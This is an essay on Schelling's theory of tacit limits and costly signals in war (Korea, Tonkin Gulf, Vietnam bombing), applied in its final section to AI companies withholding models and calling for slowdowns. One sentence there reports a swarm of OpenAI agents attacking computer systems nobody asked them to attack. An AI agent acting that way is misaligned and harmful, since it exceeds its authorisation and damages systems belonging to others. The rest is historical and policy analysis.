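# Schelling's "idiom of military action" and signals of restraint in AI

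## Schelling's 1966 account of limits in war as messages

The American economist Thomas Schelling used the phrase "idiom of military action" for the way enemies communicate in war through what they do and refrain from doing. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that two countries at war can reach an understanding about how far the fighting will go, even when they hardly speak to each other. They do this by keeping to limits so simple and conspicuous that neither side has to explain them.

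AI companies and governments also hold things back. A company may finish a model and keep it from the public, or a government may propose a pause. The question is whether a rival can read such a move as a message, as Schelling thought enemies read each other's limits in Korea. The move might signal restraint (not using, releasing or building something despite being able to) or resolve (willingness to accept losses and risks to carry out a threat or hold a position). Schelling was writing about bombs, rivers and poison gas, so any answer for AI is an analogy that depends on what he argued and how good his argument was.

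### The economist and the book

Schelling (1921–2016) studied economics at Berkeley, helped to administer the Marshall Plan and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1951, the historian Tami Davis Biddle says in *How Much for the Pen* (2021), a War Room podcast from the US Army War College. He later won the Nobel prize in economics. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) traces the modern social science of coercion to his 1966 book.

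The book starts by distinguishing brute force from coercion. A country using brute force takes what it wants, while a country using coercion threatens pain to make the other side hand it over. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," Schelling writes in the first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, and this power works best when held in reserve. One of his examples is a police hold that hurts only if the prisoner resists. An officer can knock a man out by force alone, but needs his cooperation to walk him to jail. In her introduction to the 2020 edition, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter explains that this mattered so much in the 1960s because nuclear weapons had made victory in a major war indistinguishable from catastrophe, leaving only bargaining.

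Chapters 2 and 3 deal with making threats believable and with running risks that both sides share. In chapter 4, "The Idiom of Military Action", Schelling turns to bargaining after the fighting has started.

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses threats or pressure to make an opponent act or stop what he is already doing. Schelling's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, explains why compellence is harder. A country can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to move first and set a deadline. It also has to make clear how much it wants and convince the victim that the pressure will end if he complies.

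Tacit bargaining means reaching an understanding through actions and expectations, without explicit negotiation. The two sides tend to settle on a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained this with a couple who lose each other in a department store and have to guess where to meet. Each has to pick the place that both will find obvious, whatever their own preference. When Schelling asked people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails.

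The last term is the costly signal, an action that is informative because its cost would deter a bluffer. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later modelled how state leaders use such signals, but Schelling had already made the basic point in chapter 4. He remarks there that significant actions usually carry some cost or risk and are to that extent evidence of their own credibility.

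### Two bargains in one war

Schelling argues that most wars are restrained, and that each side's restraint depends partly on the other's. He applies this even to the Second World War. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, but surrender is still a deal in which each side agrees to stop if the other does. Japan could not win in 1945, but its government could still order soldiers scattered across the Pacific to lay down their arms, which the United States badly wanted. The two world wars mostly lacked restraint before the end, and the main limit on their violence was the date it stopped.

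Schelling builds much of the chapter on the Korean War, in which both sides observed limits. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River, the border between North Korea and Manchuria. Its enemies did not bomb South Korea, not even the vital port area of Pusan. They also did not attack American bases in Japan, and they attacked American ships at sea only from shore batteries. The Soviet Union stayed out, apart perhaps from some pilots and technicians whom it never acknowledged. Within these limits, both sides fought as hard as armies had in the world wars.

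Schelling notes, following the strategist Morton Halperin, that the Chinese were willing to bomb South Korea only from North Korean airfields, which American-led air attacks kept largely unusable. Schelling takes this as an especially vivid case of reciprocity, since China would not launch raids from its own territory while the United States left that territory alone. But because the Chinese could hardly use the North Korean airfields, some of their apparent restraint was inability.

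In a limited war, the two sides bargain over both the outcome and the way they fight. Schelling compares them to business rivals who compete through advertising but not on price, and to street gangs who fight with fists and stones but not knives. Without signing anything, each side proposes limits through the pattern of its own behaviour, and the other accepts by matching it. The only enforcement is the prospect that if one side drops its restraint, the other will too.

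The chapter's central claim follows from this. Limits in war have to form a recognisable pattern and follow distinctions that both sides already know, because a proposal made through action can't include detailed terms. Diplomats with time and lawyers could draw a line of any shape across Korea, but armies that communicate by where they drop bombs can only convey something simple and conspicuous, and they get few chances to correct a misunderstanding.

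### "No gas" and "some gas"

Poison gas is the clearest example. The European countries that fought the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons, but Schelling does not think that is why they didn't use gas on the battlefield. The Protocol gave them an agreement they could choose to keep, and the threat of gas in return gave them a reason to keep it. Both sides could settle on "no gas" without having to guess what the other had in mind. They could instead have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only with warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer or made more military sense, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind, and a failed first guess might have ended all restraint.

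Schelling applies the same argument to nuclear weapons. If ten are allowed, there is no obvious reason to forbid an eleventh, and if airfields may be hit, there is no obvious reason to spare a bridge. The first use takes a great deal of soul-searching and the second takes less, so the enemy will expect the second. An all-or-none limit is more stable than a numerical ceiling. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is physically arbitrary, since a small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of TNT, but it works as a limit because people treat the two as different and expect everyone else to do so.

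The Yalu worked in the same way. The enemy could recognize the river as a limit, even though an airfield just north of it differed little, logistically, from one just south. An officer on the other side who stuck a pin in his map wherever a bomb fell would see the rule if all the pins stopped at the river, even if bombs had reached it at only a few points. If the Americans had invented an irregular line and kept to it, he would have seen a puzzling scatter of pins.

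Schelling adds that a side must be able to enforce the limit on its own forces. A pilot, for example, can recognise a river more easily than a pencil line on a map. Crossing the limit should also be easy for others to notice. It even helps that the line is arbitrary, since neither side invented it for the occasion. The Yalu was already there for both sides to accept, whereas someone would have had to propose a line ten miles from it.

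Schelling says "no Chinese" was a clear limit on troops in the Korean War, but "some Chinese" could not have been one, because nobody would have believed that two divisions would stay two. He writes as if China had simply gone in with full force. The first weeks were less clear-cut, which if anything supports his argument. By 31 October 1950, American intelligence had identified units from five Chinese divisions south of the Yalu, none of the units larger than a regiment. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found that this was "halfway between" the cases the planners had prepared for and left the right response in doubt, according to the Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. China attacked in force less than four weeks later.

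An invented example shows how much a limit's prominence can help two sides coordinate. Each side must choose one of ten possible limits without talking to the other, and a limit holds only if both choose it. If all ten look equally plausible and each side picks at random, they match one time in ten. If one limit stands out, so that each side picks it with probability 0.9, both pick it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), even though neither side has become friendlier or learned anything about what the other wants. Lucky matches on the other nine limits add about a tenth of a percentage point.

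The 0.9 is generous compared with the results of a game Schelling reports in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two rival commanders each drew a line on the same map for their troops to hold, knowing that any overlap or gap would mean a clash. Roughly six players in ten drew the line exactly along the river. At that rate, two opponents would both choose the river less than 40% of the time, which is poor odds for avoiding a war. Players who avoided the river had far worse odds of matching each other. The fifteen of them drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 ways of pairing them as opponents produced a match.

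Schelling called his sample unscientific, and in the preface to *Arms and Influence* he says that he uses historical cases mostly as illustration, not as evidence. The fact that armies did not use gas fits his theory, but generals on both sides may have thought gas was more trouble than it was worth. The logic of the argument is strong, and the games give it some support. The history shows only that tacit limits are possible, not how often they form or how long they last.

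A conspicuous limit need not be fair or sensible. In the map game, the river might leave one commander with most of the good land, and the other would have to accept this division because he could not communicate a counteroffer.

### Answering in the same currency

When one side breaks a limit, the other tends to respond within what Schelling calls an idiom, the habit of answering an action in kind so that the other side understands the answer. If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington first thought of restricting the travel of Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fishing rights. When Khrushchev complained in 1960 about flights by American U-2 spy planes, he hinted that Soviet rockets might hit the bases in Pakistan and Norway from which the planes took off. He could have threatened to sink a Pakistani ship instead, but that would have sounded bizarre.

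Schelling compares this to a farmer tying a dead chicken round the neck of the dog that killed it. He then raises the objection that a government, unlike a dog, can follow an explanation, so a country could retaliate wherever it is convenient and just say what the retaliation is for.

Part of his answer is that words are easy to say and so prove little, especially when they come from an enemy. They also come from many parts of a government at once, with leaks and corrections, whereas an action shows that somebody with authority ordered it. Matching the reply to the offence also shows the opponent that rules still exist and helps him predict the response to his next move. A reprisal, in this sense, is a limited punishment for a breach, meant to restore the limit that was broken. Schelling's fullest example is the American air raid that followed the Tonkin Gulf incident of August 1964.

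Schelling is not sure that the habit is always wise, and concedes that some of it may be intellectual laziness. There are a hundred ways to respond to an attack, and tradition spares leaders the trouble of choosing, while bureaucracies like a neat legal case. He also does not claim that the messages get through. He says most "diplomacy by maneuver" is clumsy, and that events nobody controls easily obscure it.

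Sometimes a country does better to break the established pattern, either to shock the opponent or to show that it no longer feels bound. A breach is dramatic only where people expected compliance, so a country that had never kept any limits could not send this message.

But not every escalation is a message. Schelling writes that when one side crosses a line, the other may respond for a tactical reason, because the military situation has changed and it must act or lose, or for a diplomatic one, because a breach calls for an answer regardless of military need. Syrian artillery had often shelled Israeli outposts, and Israel had returned ground fire. In late 1964 the artillery fired on civilians, and Israel responded with aircraft. Schelling had heard that Israel did so partly because it thought a serious departure from routine by Syria deserved a matching one.

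Schelling classes China's entry into the Korean War as tactical, arguing that China needed to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea and was not reacting to any particular incident. This is one of the chapter's less convincing passages. Elsewhere he counts the thirty-eighth parallel, the old line between North and South Korea, among the conspicuous lines that everybody recognises, and American-led forces had crossed it in October 1950 despite Chinese warnings. It is at least as natural to say that China was responding to a breach of that limit. The distinction still holds, but if Schelling could not apply it cleanly to his own main example, an opponent in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to do better.

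### How a limit gains strength

People expect a limit more confidently the longer others have kept it. For Schelling, the most important case was the non-use of nuclear weapons in Korea. If American commanders had used them there as a matter of course, everyone would have expected them in the next war as well. He argues that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, whenever convenient, it had a strong case for using some in Korea even without a military need, to stop the precedent from forming. When President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for "nineteen peril-filled years", Schelling commented that the nineteen years were themselves part of the reason.

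Schelling returned to the subject in a preface written in early 2008. By then the nineteen years without nuclear use had become more than sixty-two, a record he called astonishing, and he counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. This is probably the best support for the chapter, since the limit outlasted the rivalry in which it arose, though fear of retaliation and horror at the weapons would also have discouraged their use.

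### Three kinds of limited war

Near the end of the chapter, Schelling sorts limited wars into three kinds. Korea was a war of the battlefield, in which armies tried to defeat each other inside limits that both respected. Berlin and Cuba were contests in risk-taking, in which each side let the danger of a larger war grow and waited for the other to back down. The bombing of North Vietnam, which had begun in 1965, was coercive violence, in which the United States inflicted damage to make Hanoi prefer conceding to fighting on.

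Holding back means different things in these cases. On the Korean battlefield, a side that left a weapon unused signaled that the enemy could keep things as they were by leaving his own unused. In a coercive campaign, the unused weapon is the threat. The attacker has to keep an impressive capacity for damage in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid further damage. An observer who knows only that someone has a capability and is not using it therefore cannot tell whether that person is showing restraint or making a threat.

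### Four tests

The four questions below condense Schelling's chapter so that readers can apply them to other cases. The selection and wording are not his.

1. Is the limit visible? The other side has to be able to see whether one is keeping it, and a crossing should be hard to miss. A bomb north of the Yalu would have met this standard. A few unacknowledged pilots did not.
2. Is it sharp? "None" is sharp and "not many" is not. Where a limit has degrees, each further step looks like more of the same, and the opponent cannot tell which step was the breach.
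3. Can the other side reciprocate? It needs something of its own to hold back, though not necessarily the same thing: in Korea the Americans spared Manchuria while their enemies spared Pusan and the bases in Japan. North Vietnam in 1965 had no means of bombing the United States, so it had no comparable restraint to offer.
4. Does the other side recognise it as a message? An army that has run out of shells and an army that is holding its fire are equally quiet. Even an explicit warning can fail here. In the autumn of 1950 many American officials concluded that China would stay out of full-scale war, according to Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*. They had not missed the signs, as most accounts suggest. They found China's threats and the intelligence reports more and more worrying, and the prevailing judgment still did not change.

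## The test in Vietnam and what later research found

Schelling took his best example of a well-made reprisal from Vietnam, and he finished *Arms and Influence* while the United States was bombing North Vietnam. Both the reprisal and the bombing campaign look worse in hindsight.

### Tonkin Gulf

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in international waters. Two nights later, American ships reported a second attack, and President Johnson sent aircraft against North Vietnamese naval bases. While the raid was under way, he said on television that the response would be "limited and fitting". All but one of the thirty-three senators on the two committees concerned thought his response was right.

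Schelling admired the raid too, calling it an expressive bit of "repartee" carried out by pilots more than by speechwriters. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he wrote that nearly everyone found the action neatly tailored, except possibly the North Vietnamese and the Chinese. Their judgment mattered most, he added, because the next step was up to them. He guessed that even they might have agreed, but he had no evidence of what they thought.

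The first attack undoubtedly happened, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). Historians had long argued that the second did not, and in 2005 the National Security Agency declassified an article by its own historian, Robert Hanyok, that confirmed they were right, according to the National Security Archive (2005).

Schelling could not have known in 1966 that North Vietnamese boats had attacked nobody on 4 August, but this fact undermines his example. A reprisal conveys a message only if both sides know what it is for. Hanoi knew there had been no attack that day, so its leaders could have taken the raid for a late response to the first attack or for a pretext. Either way, they would not have learned the rule that Washington thought it was teaching.

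Washington then blurred the rule further. Daniel Ellsberg, a defense analyst who worked in the Pentagon at the time, observed in a 1970 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, that the government had tied the raid to attacks on Americans and not to Hanoi's support for the guerrillas in the South. Later in 1964, attacks on American planes at Bien Hoa and on an officers' billet in Saigon brought no response.

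### From reprisal to sustained bombing

In February 1965, Viet Cong guerrillas raided an outpost near Pleiku in South Vietnam and killed eight Americans. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, proposed a policy of strikes he called "sustained reprisal", which would answer the whole guerrilla campaign in the South. Bundy (1965) explained in *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965* that once the strikes were under way, the government would not need to connect each one to a particular outrage and could publish weekly lists of outrages instead.

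Bundy dropped the one-for-one match between attacks and reprisals because, if bombing followed only spectacular attacks, Hanoi could avoid it by giving up a small part of its effort. To stop a continuous campaign, Hanoi would have to give up enough for the South Vietnamese government to have a good chance of winning. This was compellence, although Bundy called it reprisal. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, traces how the reprisal idea gradually turned into sustained, graduated bombing.

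Unlike a reprisal in Schelling's sense, Bundy's plan had no broken limit to restore. He wanted the bombing to rise and fall visibly with the level of violence in the South, which raises the same problem as "some gas". Hanoi would have had to work out, from the weekly lists and its own damage reports, how far it had to reduce the violence to get a given reduction in the bombing.

Nor was Hanoi the main audience. Bundy wrote that the immediate targets were the minds of the South Vietnamese and of the Viet Cong, and he treated Hanoi's will as a longer-range matter. He put the odds of success somewhere between 25% and 75%, and thought the policy worthwhile even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could. That made the bombing a weaker signal of resolve. If a government would bomb anyway for the sake of other audiences, its bombing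 reveals less about how far it will go to change the enemy's mind. (The historical success rate of compellence is only 35%, according to the China and the World Program's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), a summary of a chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss.)

Schelling had reservations about treating the bombing as a model. It was one-sided, and he wrote that the case did not show how such a war might go if both sides could bomb each other. The guerrillas had also been using terror against civilians before the bombing started, so the war had never been simply a contest between armies. Nuclear weapons, which could make such an exchange escalate fastest, played no part.

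The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to October 1968. By 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam and was no closer to its goals.

### Why pressure worked over Cuba

Ellsberg took part in decisions on both the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Vietnam, and was struck by how similar the arguments sounded. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, favoured a blockade of Cuba as limited pressure that the United States could increase as needed. In late 1964 his aide John McNaughton proposed "progressive squeeze-and-talk" against North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large opening attack both times. Yet threats and manoeuvres had been enough against the Soviet Union, while officials correctly expected that nothing less than bombing could work against North Vietnam, a small agricultural country, and that even bombing would probably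 fail.

Ellsberg explained this with an idea from his earlier work on blackmail. A victim's "critical risk" is how sure he must be that a threat is real before he gives in. The threat succeeds if the risk he perceives is higher than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim would lose 10 by yielding and 100 if he were punished. He should yield once he thinks the punishment is more than 10% likely. If he would lose 80 by yielding, he should yield only if he thinks the same punishment is more than 80% likely. Ellsberg thought that Hanoi's critical risk was much higher than Moscow's had been, that the risk it perceived was much lower, and that the United States could do very little to change either.

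| | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Remove the missiles | Withdraw men and stop supporting the insurgency, but officials never spelled this out to Hanoi |
| Stakes | Americans saw a direct threat to their lives; Moscow could comply and survive | Hanoi's leaders saw a vital struggle; most Americans did not |
| Compliance | Moscow controlled the missiles and could ship them home | Officials were not sure that any pressure could bring Hanoi to comply |
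| Further threats | An air strike could destroy the missiles, and Congress and allies backed Kennedy | Bombing could punish but could not stop men moving south, and public support was doubtful |
| Channels | The two heads of state had regular and fairly trusted contact | Senior American officials knew almost nothing about their opponents |

American officials kept the demands vague partly on purpose. They disagreed about what to ask for, and a clearer message might have split the government. Some also did not want to commit the country to terms it might later have to compromise on. Ellsberg says squeeze-and-talk attracted a diverse coalition of advisers partly because it left open what the talk would be about.

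The 1964 election did more to undermine Johnson's warnings to Hanoi, because he was also campaigning against Barry Goldwater's recklessness, including his proposals to bomb. Ellsberg thought Hanoi probably concluded, correctly, that an American president gained votes by implying he would stay out of a large war in Asia.

The Cuban missile crisis was also less of a success for tacit signalling than it seemed at the time. At the end, Robert Kennedy gave the Soviet ambassador a private, spoken ultimatum and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. The naval moves and public support made the ultimatum believable, but they had not removed the Soviet missiles from Cuba by themselves. The success was dangerous, too. Ellsberg cites research suggesting that many of Kennedy's advisers had put the risk of nuclear war at around one in three.

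His comparison persuasively explains why Vietnam was the harder case. But it can't show which differences mattered most, because it covers only two crises and nearly all the differences made Vietnam harder.

### How it looked from Hanoi

In 1970 Ellsberg had to infer what Hanoi's leaders were thinking. Some of them later gave their own accounts at meetings that McNamara organised with his former enemies between 1995 and 1998. Their testimony calls for some caution. Shipler (1997) reported in *Robert McNamara and the Ghosts of Vietnam* that the Vietnamese hosts never produced the archival documents they had promised, and that the delegates had written orders not to give interviews.

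The testimony most damaging to Schelling's idea concerns the attack on Pleiku. General Dang Vu Hiep, who took part in it as a young officer, said that his local commander had ordered it and Hanoi had not. Karnow reports in *Never Again* (1999) that the attackers did not know there were Americans at the outpost. General Vo Nguyen Giap told McNamara that a local officer had also set off the first attack in the Tonkin Gulf. Schelling had assumed that an action would show that somebody in authority had ordered it, but if the generals were right, Washington twice mistook a local decision for a message from Hanoi.

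Karnow doubts that the truth about Pleiku would have stopped Johnson. Hanoi was guiding and supporting the insurgency regardless of who ordered the raid.

American restraint did not send the intended message either. According to HistoryNet, the party leader Le Duan wrote to one of his generals in November 1965 that the United States was unlikely to widen the war by attacking the North, because that might provoke North Vietnam's allies. The United States had already been bombing the North for months, so he presumably meant an invasion. Washington wanted the force it held back to work as a threat of worse to come, but Le Duan thought the Americans were afraid to use it, and he was at least partly right.

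Officials in Hanoi also dismissed the American offers to negotiate as propaganda meant to make Johnson look like the peacemaker. In 1997, McNamara pounded the table as he insisted that most of the offers were not primarily propaganda.

These accounts make the war sound like a series of misreadings, which was the lesson McNamara had hoped to draw. Giap disagreed. "I don't believe we misunderstood you," he told McNamara, and he said his side would do nothing differently. He may have been defending a national myth, but a clear threat can also fail because the other side would rather take the punishment than give in. The evidence from Hanoi supports both explanations, and better signalling would have prevented only the misreadings.

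According to *Decoding Diplomacy*, from Stanford's Shorenstein APARC, North Vietnam rejected every overture until Johnson announced in 1968 that he would stop bombing above the 20th parallel. It then agreed to talk. A line of latitude is the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling recommended. But Johnson also announced in that speech that he would not run again, and the Tet Offensive had shaken American support for the war two months earlier, so North Vietnam's decision can't be attributed to the bombing limit alone.

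In *When Governments Collide*, the political scientist Wallace Thies (1980) examined the American side of the campaign. He found three assumptions behind it, all much less reliable than officials had expected: that gradual escalation would bring compliance, that governments could "orchestrate" words and deeds into clear signals, and that they could turn force on and off at will. Thies blamed strategists, including Schelling, for treating governments as single rational actors. Ellsberg had made the same complaint ten years earlier, objecting that strategists wrote about conflict as a duel between the President and one personal enemy.

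### Did officials get the idea from Schelling?

The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote in Slate in 2005 that Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept" when they looked for ways to step up the war in early 1964. History News Network excerpted the article as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*.

The personal connections were close. Schelling and McNaughton had been friends since the Marshall Plan. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) recounts that when the Pentagon offered Schelling a post in the winter of 1960–61, he recommended McNaughton instead and promised to advise him. Bundy and McNaughton had both played in crisis games that Schelling ran in 1961. When McNaughton later asked him what sort of bombing would send Hanoi the right signal, Schelling reasoned that a campaign should last no more than a few weeks but, according to Kaplan, was otherwise "stumped".

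This story hurts Schelling's reputation, but it also weakens the claim that he designed the campaign. He had little advice to give, and the government ignored the one definite part of it for more than three years. Sent still calls Rolling Thunder a campaign inspired by Schelling, but her account relies heavily on Kaplan's earlier book, so it is not independent evidence.

Ellsberg thought a direct influence "highly unlikely". Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, two of Kennedy's advisers, had proposed coercing the North as early as 1961, and Ellsberg believed Schelling was theorizing what people in those circles already assumed. Ellsberg might have been generous because he had been Schelling's student, but the rest of his paper strongly criticizes the theory. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) likewise called it remarkably unfair of the writer Todd Gitlin to trace the bombing to Schelling's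 games.

Ellsberg's version fits the evidence better. He also argued that the resemblance was close enough to make Vietnam a fair test of the theory, regardless of who had borrowed from whom. Vietnam was a fair test of the theory as it applies to coercive bombing, but chapter 4 is mostly about limits that both sides keep, and some of the sharpest limits in Vietnam held. The United States used no nuclear weapons and did not invade the North.

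Even here, nobody can be sure that there was a bargain. Ellsberg attributed American restraint to fear of war with China or Russia, to public opinion, and perhaps to Johnson's scruples. Echevarria (2021) points out in *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* that tacit agreements may never have existed. Two sides that each hold back for their own reasons would look much the same from outside as two sides keeping an agreement.

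### A laboratory test of reassurance

Laboratory experiments can at least remove the confusion about who ordered what. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had modelled a simpler problem, in which two players would both like to cooperate but each fears that the other is only pretending. He proposed starting with a gesture of intermediate size, small enough that a benign player will risk it but large enough that a hostile player won't make it, because that would mean giving up the chance to cheat. In theory, such a gesture exists no matter how little the players trust each other.

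Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, over 18 sessions at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random for a two-round game. Each player knew his own type and the chance that his partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and $0.33 each if both defected. A benign player who defected on a cooperator got $0.67, and the cooperator got nothing. Hostile players instead got $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting on a cooperator, so they did best by defecting. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a weight between 0.2 and 2.

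With these payoffs, cooperating in the first round costs a hostile player a third of a dollar times the weight, whatever his partner does. If this fools a benign partner, the hostile player makes $1 in the second round instead of $0.33. When only a third of partners are benign, the expected gain is about 22 cents, so pretending to be benign pays at any weight below two-thirds. Above two-thirds it doesn't pay, but a benign player should still be willing to risk cooperating until the weight reaches 2.

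The players' behavior shifted in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from benign players, so a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign. That share rose to nearly 85% at the highest stakes, and players trusted signals more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

The model predicted that benign pairs would always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Even under the best conditions, with high trust and equal stakes in both rounds, they ended up cooperating only 54% of the time. When trust was low, they failed 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, although Kydd had argued that early distrust need not prevent cooperation.

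Much of this was excessive caution. With high trust and a weight of 0.6, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by defecting. Yet across all the conditions where cooperating was the better choice, benign players defected 43% of the time. Those who defected also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79% for those who cooperated.

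So well-meaning players can get their partners to recognise their good intentions, but not reliably. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials might do better than undergraduates, though they don't think this is obvious. The task was also easier in the laboratory than it is for governments, because every player knew the two possible moves and saw which one his partner had chosen. Only the partner's motive was in doubt, whereas in Vietnam the two sides did not even agree on whether an attack had taken place. However, the players could not talk to each other or offer side deals, and Kennedy did both in 1962.

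## AI companies that withhold or delay models, 2019 to 2026

AI companies know less about each other's moves than the players in that experiment did. They can see what their rivals release, but usually have to guess what those rivals are training and why they haven't released a finished model.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Some people praised the decision as a responsible precedent while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, and AI companies that withhold models have drawn both reactions ever since.

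Anthropic had a first version of its Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner read the delay as a costly signal. They argued that by waiting until another company had a comparable product, Anthropic gave up revenue and showed that it did not want to set off a careless rush. They also thought hardly anyone had noticed, because Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website.

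Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained to her that *Decoding Intentions* criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor. She defended the paper as academic work. The board fired Altman in November 2023, a few weeks after the paper came out and for reasons that went beyond it. He was back within days, and Toner left the board. The paper became an example of one of the lessons in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, that not all signals are intentional. It was meant to advise policymakers, but Altman took a few paragraphs as a director's public judgment of her own company.

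### Four kinds of costly signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner sort costly signals by when the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. The sender pays only if it backs down. An AI company might promise to test its models before releasing them.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, whatever the sender does later. Building a large test facility is an example.
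- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to lasting checks on its AI systems or on how its data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back. A company that invests in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, may lose sales now and win customers later.

"Decoding Intentions" classed the Claude delay as an installment cost, although it could equally be called a sunk cost. The more important question is whether the cost would have deterred a company that only wanted to look careful. The cost turned out to be large because ChatGPT captured the public's attention in the meantime. But Anthropic could not have known that in 2022, and how informative the delay is as a signal depends on the loss the company expected at the time.

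### A dropped pledge and a restricted model

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical timeline, places the end of a binding commitment, presumably this one, between company valuations of $183 billion and $380 billion. Investors did not punish the retreat. By June the company was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A pledge binds a company only if somebody will penalize it for breaking the pledge, and here nobody with enough leverage did.

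On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for a broad release. It gave access to selected partners instead, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

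The restriction on Mythos could have been simple caution, a display of capability, or marketing. Rivals can learn a good deal about how far ahead Anthropic is from 244 pages about a product that few can buy. Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper on how AI developers show good intentions, treats the difficulty of interpreting such signals as a general one, because the same signal can mean different things in different contexts and some signals are easy to fake.

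Withholding Mythos would have been an easy signal to fake if the model had been ordinary. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. This is evidence against pure marketing, but it doesn't show whether the company acted out of caution or for display, because either would require a dangerous model.

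Like "some gas" in Schelling's example, "selected partners" (forty companies, by techtrenches.dev's count) is too vague a limit for rivals to copy easily. But Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start, and a temporary, somewhat arbitrary restriction can do that well.

### The September call to slow down

In June, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

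Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting. Anthropic took on only one step alone, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like that of employees. He left limits on the rate of progress to be coordinated among companies in democratic countries and, later, among governments worldwide.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, answered within hours, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, and Google's leaders agreed too. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The replies gave no such assurance, because a company can agree that everyone should slow down without slowing down itself.

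The Chinese state-run press saw US AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a bid for market dominance. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong accused the leading companies of trying to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The reporters wrote that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly, and they mostly cited the companies' conduct as evidence. Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record stock listing, Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month.

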